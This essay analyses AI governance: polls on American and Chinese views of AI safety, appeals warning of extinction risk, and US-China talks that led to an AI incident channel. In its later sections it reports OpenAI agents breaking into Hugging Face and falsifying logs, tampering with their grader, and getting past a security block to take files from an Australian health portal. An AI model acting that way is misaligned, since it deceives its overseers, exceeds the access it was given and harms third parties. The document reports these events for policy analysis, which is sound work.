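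These results are compatible because voters can want America to lead in AI and also support rules. A voter might rate American leadership 9 out of 10 and public safety 10 out of 10, and a poll with separate questions on each would record strong support for both. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports both preferences in a single sample. Change Research, the polling firm where Swartz works, surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025. A majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development of AI, and a majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive.

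### Making people choose

In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose the rules, even if this might mean giving up the lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. Swartz does not give the size of the majority or the wording of the question, so it is hard to judge how firm the preference was.

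Napolitan News Service, which published its wording, got a less decisive result. In March 2026 it asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk. Forty-three per cent chose "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation", while 33 per cent chose strict regulations that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Among those who picked a side, 57 per cent were more worried about limited regulation, which is consistent with the majority in the April poll. Another 23 per cent were unsure, and a politician who warns about China might still win them over.

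*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll in which limits on AI had more support than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, commissioned the poll. Because the sponsor had an interest in the result, the poll adds little to the others.

A question that has people choose between AI rules and keeping the lead over China is also worded as if rules would slow the country down. Some people may choose rules because they don't believe this. Sheehan, for example, does not believe it of Trump's testing order. Others may choose rules because they think China is already ahead. Their answers would then show little about how much they would sacrifice for safety if choosing rules did mean losing a lead.

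### Americans and Chinese on international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States how governments should regulate AI. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults in December 2025, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals about AI at work, in policing and in war.

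The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated the effect of each feature from how often people chose proposals that had it. Across all seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect.

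Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but so slightly that the difference could be due to chance. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference. People in the other five countries preferred international rules. Overall, support for international rules was strongest for military AI, but people in China strongly favoured national rules for it. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international rules because their countries have a competitive position to protect.

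The Chinese public might still accept an agreement with the United States. The proposals did not mention that country, and someone could prefer national rules while accepting a treaty that each government enforces at home. Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 5.4 in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may also have been cautious about what they told a pollster.

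In the Fox News poll, 51 per cent of American voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while a similar share of Republicans preferred independence. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) had found more support for international control. Over half of the 400 American voters surveyed wanted treaties, international organisations and NGOs to manage the risks of advanced AI. But the main alternatives in that survey were companies and national governments, which many voters distrust, and the question did not mention the loss of American independence.

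Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 120 AI researchers the same questions. Over half of them also preferred international bodies, but they thought AI's dangers were less likely and less severe than voters did, and a smaller share wanted to slow development. The team had invited 8,000 researchers, so those who answered may not be typical.

Americans have limited hopes of cooperation with China on AI. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put the chance that the two countries could cooperate at an average of 48 per cent for making AI safe and aligned with human values, and 40 per cent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy. In the Annenberg survey, only 5 per cent expected AI to improve relations between the two countries.

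### The public and the people who decide

Most of these polls were about regulation, which is part of ordinary politics. A government that wanted extraordinary measures, such as letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres, could not assume that people who favour "stricter rules" would accept them. Zhang and Dafoe came closer to testing support for such measures with their statement about giving up some American advantages, but they did not specify which ones. The polls of early 2026 also came before the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, so support for stronger measures may have grown since.

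None of these surveys included the officials who decide on export controls or negotiate with Beijing. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high incomes, advanced education and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The better-off group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker, but the two groups did not differ significantly on international rules. Officials mostly come from the better-off group, but they also have secret information and institutional duties that others in the group lack.

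The public has the most influence when elected legislators decide. *The AI Safety Majority*, a report by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that only 16 per cent of voters would bar states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected such a ban almost unanimously in 2025, though senators also had other reasons.

Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that public opinion had not shaped much of the debate about AI, but they expected its influence to grow. The president can still act regardless of public opinion. In a Fox News poll conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026, 77 per cent of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Three days after the poll ended, Trump cancelled the signing of his order on testing advanced models.

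## Attempts to present advanced AI as a danger to everyone

Voters cannot slow AI development themselves, so people who think it endangers humanity have mostly appealed to the governments and companies that can. The appeals began in earnest in 2023, the year the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a much longer appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and later that month he and others briefed the United Nations Security Council. The table compares seven appeals on five questions.

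| Appeal | Who spoke | Whose survival | Threat | Measure requested | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Scientists and company heads | Humanity | AI | None, beyond making the risk a priority | Some political leaders, in speeches |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | People everywhere, though it does not mention survival | The most capable models | Joint research and more meetings | The signatories, including the United States and China |
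| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Over 200 scientists and public figures | Humanity | Certain uses and behaviours of AI | An enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 | Individual signers |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, politicians and celebrities | Humanity, along with people's freedom and livelihoods | Superintelligence | A conditional ban | Many individual signers, but no major government |
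| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | Not named in the request | Automated AI development | Tools for slowing it | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Humanity, with the American lead also protected | AI beyond human control | Slower gains in capability | Several rival companies, in part |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | Company heads and a leading scientist | Humanity | Loss of control and biological weapons | Bans, testing standards and incident reports | Britain, France and China, in general terms |

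### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. No leading company stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company that July.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked for much less in May. The signers of its one-sentence statement declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is an incomplete securitizing move because it names no measure, so a company head could sign it without changing anything. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von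 der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated it almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament that September.

Two months later, at Bletchley Park in England, governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again, which led to the International AI Safety Report, but none accepted a limit on any model. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, while the British government objected that the statement did too little to address national security.

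### Demands for prohibitions

The appeals of autumn 2025 were more specific. The red-lines campaigners wanted governments to agree on things that no AI system should do or be used for, such as copying itself without permission or deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Two days after they published their call, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at a Security Council debate that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (Mishra, 2025, *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*). A year later, about three months before the campaigners' deadline, governments were still arguing over whether to have global rules at all.

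The superintelligence statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, went furthest. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama and Biden. The company heads who had signed the extinction statement did not sign. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, attracted a similarly broad coalition the following March, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

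### Warnings from inside the companies

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people who build AI became the most prominent source of warnings. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by SmarterX). It had 1,324 signers within days, according to Willison (2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

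CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) treated the employees' open letter as a demand to slow down now. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) more accurately described it as a request for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. The weaker request was easier for employers to support. In its endorsement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

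The warnings became more urgent in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

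Amodei's essay appeared days later. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face attackers would have been far more dangerous with greater abilities. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a similar group of agents could take control of computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

- AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees.
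- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, provided that each side could check compliance.

The Anthropic co-founder did not want companies to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also argued that slowing down need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI" and supported keeping advanced chips from China. His essay therefore presents AI as a danger to everyone but treats China as a rival that must not catch up.

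Chinese critics concentrated on the second part. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. Amodei's first step is fairer than Baruch's terms, because Anthropic accepted evaluators before anyone else had to. His position on China is less even-handed, because American companies would slow down while ahead and China would still be short of chips. He could reply, probably correctly, that no American government would agree to slow down if China could use the time to overtake the United States, but that gives Beijing little reason to join.

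Other companies supported him selectively. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that Mark Zuckerberg withheld his support.

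### The Security Council's answer

The UN Security Council is the closest thing to an official audience for claims about humanity's survival. Its decisions can bind every UN member, although the United States, China and three other countries can veto them. It had discussed AI several times since 2023, when China's representative said the technology must not become a "runaway horse". On 23 September 2026 it heard from Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Bengio told members that they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

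Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and an international system for reporting serious incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France wanted an international framework and that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator. He argued that nobody can effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). Under the risk logic that Corry describes, this lack of understanding would be a reason for precaution.

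Guterres used that logic when he opened the General Assembly's debate the day before. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reported that he called the danger "technology without accountability" and compared what was needed to the arrangements that kept Cold War rivals from nuclear catastrophe. He wanted "responsible pacing" of AI, shared testing and independent oversight.

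This support has produced very few obligations. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord encourages outside checks but has no legal force. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that came close to turning the center's warning into law before Governor Newsom vetoed it. In November, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, and limit how fast AI may improve itself. He wrote that a pause was still "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

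### Sears's reading four years on

Sears classed AI as a failed macrosecuritization in his 2022 dissertation, which he defended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His account of the case starts in 2014, when Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". He argued that such warnings failed because the great powers came to see AI as a source of national strength. Sears died in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, he had been planning a paper on superintelligence and the "tragedy of great power politics".

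By his definition the attempt is still failing, because the great powers have not acted together on the warnings. But one of his three conditions, domestic groups' pressure on the government, has changed. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for limits on their own industry. The rivalry with China and the president's beliefs stayed much the same, and American policy went no further than a voluntary accord. This makes AI a better test of which conditions matter most than 1946, when all three favored the same outcome. The result suggests that company support matters less than the other two conditions, although that support was partial and only a few months old.

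Trump's reasons fit Sears's theory less well, because the theory is mainly about how fear of a rival weighs against fear of the technology, and less about greed or disbelief. Trump told the General Assembly that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A leader who calls the danger a hoax and expects great wealth can reject restraint without fearing a rival.

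It may also be too early to call the attempt a failure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came twenty-two years after the Baruch Plan, and an observer in 1950 would have said that efforts to control nuclear weapons had failed. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years will think there is less time to control AI.

### Why the case is hard to make

Experts on ozone could point to measurements over Antarctica, and everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima. By contrast, nobody can measure how close a model is to permanently escaping human control, and specialists disagree about whether one ever will. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This is striking because their careers depend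 on the field, but a politician who wants to go faster can still find experts who support that.

Governments also want these systems. Nixon's advisers saw little military use for biological weapons, whereas the Pentagon was eager to use Anthropic's models. When Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon punished the company by labelling it a "supply chain risk", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Military officials who want more access to a model will not readily accept that its existence endangers everyone.

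The people warning about advanced AI also sell it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering when Amodei published his essay, and that Musk's company had raised $20 billion. Some readers took the essay for marketing, since warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But Amodei was asking for outside inspectors and legal limits, which most companies try to avoid before selling shares. He and others who build the technology also know things about it that outsiders don't, as Oppenheimer did about the atomic bomb.

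Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that may each prefer a slower race but fear losing to whoever does not slow down. They can't simply agree to slow down together, because competition law generally forbids rivals to restrict output jointly. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government help for legal reasons, so the companies depend on the government, which they have found the hardest audience to persuade.

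### Whether extinction claims do harm

Critics object that talk of extinction is speculation and draws attention away from harm that AI already does. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some writers assumed that machines would become conscious, others calculated tipping points from guesses, and few considered who owns the technology or what infrastructure it needs. The review draws on the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of "if and then" arguments, in which a writer raises a possibility and soon treats it as something we must act on. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to focus instead on how people build and use AI today, including the power of large technology companies and the policing of vulnerable groups.

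Their review is good evidence about the quality of the academic literature, but weaker evidence about how dangerous advanced AI is. They searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and left out work that had not been peer reviewed, which includes much of the testing of advanced models.

The claim that extinction talk distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments do not show whether legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money, neglect one danger for the other. Britain's institute did drop bias from its announced priorities,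 but it justified the change on grounds of security rather than human survival.

A second objection is that a few strong actors could use the language of human survival to serve themselves, as Hobson and Corry warned. Critics can find some support for this in Amodei's proposals, under which companies already at the front would help set the standards and the pace. Anthropic also did not sign an open letter defending models that anyone can download. According to Willison, Amodei instead called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of American models, though he said that Anthropic had never wanted to ban open models. The danger may justify such measures even if they also protect Anthropic's business. At another Security Council debate in November, Guterres complained that developing countries had had little influence over technologies that would shape their societies, as Yeni Şafak's *UN chief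 warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reported. Embedded evaluators are harder to criticise on these grounds, because they would restrict the largest companies first.

Defenders of the warnings can now cite the break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents also tried to tamper with the system that graded them, so critics can no longer call AI acting against its developers' intentions purely hypothetical. But the developers regained control, and it is still only a prediction that such behaviour could lead to human extinction. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who criticised the use of AI in weapons, maintains that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence. She also warns that unreliable models could cause catastrophic failures if used to run nuclear systems, so she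 and the people she criticises disagree more about how AI could cause a disaster than about whether it could.

The break-ins may be early signs of systems that people cannot control, or companies may have run powerful software carelessly. Either explanation would justify sending in outside inspectors. If carelessness was the main cause, better containment might be enough, and the case for slowing the whole industry would be much weaker.

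## Whether Washington and Beijing treat advanced AI as a shared danger

The scientists and company heads who asked for slower AI development in 2026 had to persuade Beijing as well as Washington, because neither government was likely to hold back for long while the other went ahead. Both governments say people must stay in control of AI. They held official talks about its dangers in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

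### Development and security in China

China's leaders also treat AI as a security issue, but mostly as a reason to build it faster. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that the central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, scholars and the public. Even a one-party state needs their support, since local officials do much of the spending and companies do much of the research. Zeng thought the language appealed because of an old fear that technological weakness leaves China exposed to foreign powers, and because of the Communist Party's concern for its own rule. Rivalry with the United States strengthened the trend towards treating AI as a security issue. He warned that this trend could harm China's own ambitions by encouraging an inward-looking technological nationalism.

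The Party usually tells officials to balance "development and security". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so a rule about AI *anquan* may concern censorship, leaked data, foreign spies or a system that escapes control. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. At the Politburo meeting of April 2025, Xi Jinping said that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, but he also asked for "controllable" hardware and software, meaning technology that foreigners could not cut off.

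Some official Chinese documents refer to losing control of AI. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, a complaint aimed at Washington. China's national safety framework, revised in September 2025, includes loss of control among the dangers developers should prevent.

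Other risks often get more attention. After the September 2026 summit, China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) listed disinformation, privacy leaks, entrenched discrimination and malicious misuse as the spreading dangers. It mentioned human control as a general principle and objected to technology and trade barriers.

Chinese scientists have been more explicit. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed a statement in Beijing with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, argues that AI safety should be on the agenda of high-level talks with the United States because instability created by AI in one country can quickly spread to others. What scholars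 write in English for foreign readers may not reflect the beliefs of Chinese leaders. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials found American talk of losing control "a bit abstract".

### Why each side suspects the other's warnings

Sullivan also said Chinese officials "naturally" see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, since the United States had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, a year before the two presidents agreed to talk about AI risks, and Sullivan had said the aim was as large a lead as possible. A limit on the most advanced models would restrict American companies first, because they build most of those models. But it could also stop Chinese companies from catching up, and China would still be short of chips.

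The same problem returned in 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

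American officials have a matching suspicion, which goes beyond Daniel Remler's doubts about China's lack of interest in AGI. According to the Los Angeles Times, they worry about a pattern in which China says it is behind, wins concessions for that reason and then gains an advantage. They cite China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity agreement with the Obama administration.

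Each government can therefore interpret the other's warnings about a shared danger as a bargaining tactic. But a warning can be sincere and still benefit the government that gives it, so evidence of self-interest does not show whether either government believes its own warnings.

### The talks of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls.

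Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* blames a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The two governments may also have wanted different things from the meeting. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing seemed to treat it as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialised discussion of national security and technology.

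Better-matched delegations might have had a more technical conversation, but they would not have resolved the dispute over chips. Chhabra had helped design the chip controls, so Chinese officials were discussing shared risks with one of the people responsible for their main grievance.

The two governments later agreed to arrange a second round but did not hold one before Biden left office. They did reach one agreement in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

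The promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which must stay with humans, though some accounts describe it as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. An early warning system could still use AI to alert a president to incoming missiles, as long as the president decided how to respond. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. His paper *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* calls for the two countries to look instead for red lines that both can accept.

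The Lima statement required little of the United States, which had announced a similar policy in 2022. China had not previously joined the United States in making this commitment, so its agreement was the more significant change. The statement gave neither government a way to check the other's systems.

### From Mythos to the incident channel

Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the talks but found them uninterested. They changed their minds in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, American officials said they wanted a channel for AI emergencies, similar to the channels the two countries already had in other fields. After the visit, a Chinese spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental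 dialogue on AI* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed the details on 20 September. Bessent said the next task was to agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors", as quoted in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Both could threaten the two countries without either government intending it. The American side had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

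The leaders approved a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". China's published list of eight agreed points uses almost the same words. Both texts announce the channel, but neither defines an incident or limits what anyone may build. The next exchange would take place by November according to the American text, and in November according to the Chinese one.

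The two sides differ most clearly in what they call the technology. According to the White House, both agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list keeps "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". That statement does not adopt the American term.

The Chinese announcement also says the two countries' armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It lists this separately from the AI agreement, although responding to a mistake by a military AI system might require both.

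The leaders' remarks differed more than the texts did. Xi said AI must remain under human control and benefit people, while Trump wrote that it should be left as it was, according to Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026).

### What followed in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to use the next exchange to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in command of them.

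Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but the United States had not yet published its own. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for November. The presidents' discussion of AI does not show that technical staff compared tests or agreed on procedures.

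There is little evidence that the incident channel is operating. In an interview broadcast on Chinese state television in early October (CCTV News, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026), Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood it was already running. But on 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government is known to have used it. A short delay would not be a sign of failure, since the Cold War hotline began working about ten weeks after its memorandum.

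The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes further than the Lima statement, which required human control only over the use of nuclear weapons and otherwise asked for prudence in developing military AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Nobody has said what makes an operation "major", or how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy the promise while relying entirely on the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in the same report that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI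 recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to people.

### What an incident channel would cover

Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents show why governments want a channel for communicating about AI. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what OpenAI had intended as a test. The agents falsified logs to hide their actions, according to VOA. OpenAI's August report says the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By then, the attack had been over for a week and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

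The other break-in took much longer to come to light. CCTV News reports that in June an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian health data when a security measure blocked it. The agent found a way into a government health data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this in August and informed Australia on 10 September.

The programme also retold a CNN story in which an American military analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. Chinese state television has an interest in publicising American failures, but two of the three stories also appeared in Western media, and the third concerns an incident for which OpenAI apologised.

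Experts disagree about which events the two governments should report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. The table applies these two suggestions to the three events.

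| Event | Unauthorised access in the United States or China | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| Agent enters Australian health portal | No, because the portal belonged to a third country | Probably not |
| Chatbot misreports a ship's cargo | No | No, though the boarding might have caused some |

Triolo's rule would cover only one of the three events, and Chan's might cover none. Yet the ship incident most resembles the radar errors that worried American and Soviet leaders. If the ship had been Chinese, a mistaken boarding could have started the kind of crisis the channel is meant to prevent. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases, but it could produce so many notices that officials stopped reading them carefully.

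### How far the nuclear precedent applies

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents required each government to warn the other immediately. The governments owned the weapons and operated the radars, so they usually knew of a fault first. In the two break-ins of 2026, the American government depended on a private company that took days or weeks to discover what its agents had done.

Triolo therefore thinks each country first needs a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. California law gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state agency. China requires network operators to report ordinary cybersecurity incidents much faster, but its rules do not ensure that a company will recognise an AI agent as the cause. Neither arrangement would by itself get a warning to the other country's government in time.

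AI accidents may leave more time to send a message than nuclear ones. A missile crosses the world in about half an hour, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. A message on the second day would have come too late to prevent the break-in, but it could still have helped the victim. A faster attack on a power network might leave no time for a message.

AI accidents are also harder to tell from attacks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, but the victim may see the same intrusion in both cases. If Washington told Beijing that a runaway agent had entered a Chinese ministry's computers, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same message as an excuse. In 1967, Soviet leaders could watch where American carrier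 planes went, but a government cannot easily confirm from outside why another country's software behaved as it did.

Evidence that would make the explanation believable may be secret. Logs could show that nobody ordered the attack, but they might also reveal an unrepaired flaw in widely used software or details of an unreleased model. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that its durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could reduce the problem by limiting the first message to the agents' identities, what they may do next and how to block them, and argue about the cause later.

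The United States might also send China more warnings than it receives, because American companies run most of the leading models and reported the best-known break-ins of 2026. American officials might resent that, or fear that each notice would reveal to a competitor what their companies' models can do. But Chinese companies also run increasingly capable agents, and China would gain little from the channel if the United States stopped using it.

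The nuclear comparison holds best for the two governments' shared interest in not losing control of AI. In an interview shown by CCTV News, Hinton pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent a nuclear war that neither wanted, and he argued that no country wants AI to take over. In Arthur Stein's terms, losing control of AI is a common aversion. Governments can want to avoid it without trusting each other's motives, but they have to believe that it could happen.

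### Safety research that rivals could share

Bessent's plan to compare testing methods raises the question of what each side can safely show the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in an area could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable areas.

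Verification researchers look for ways to confirm a claim about an AI system without revealing everything about it. One aim is to show that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size while keeping the model secret. Both countries would need to trust such a method before relying on it, so each has a reason to help design it and look for weaknesses. A shared protocol can be as simple as a procedure for stopping an agent that has left its test environment.

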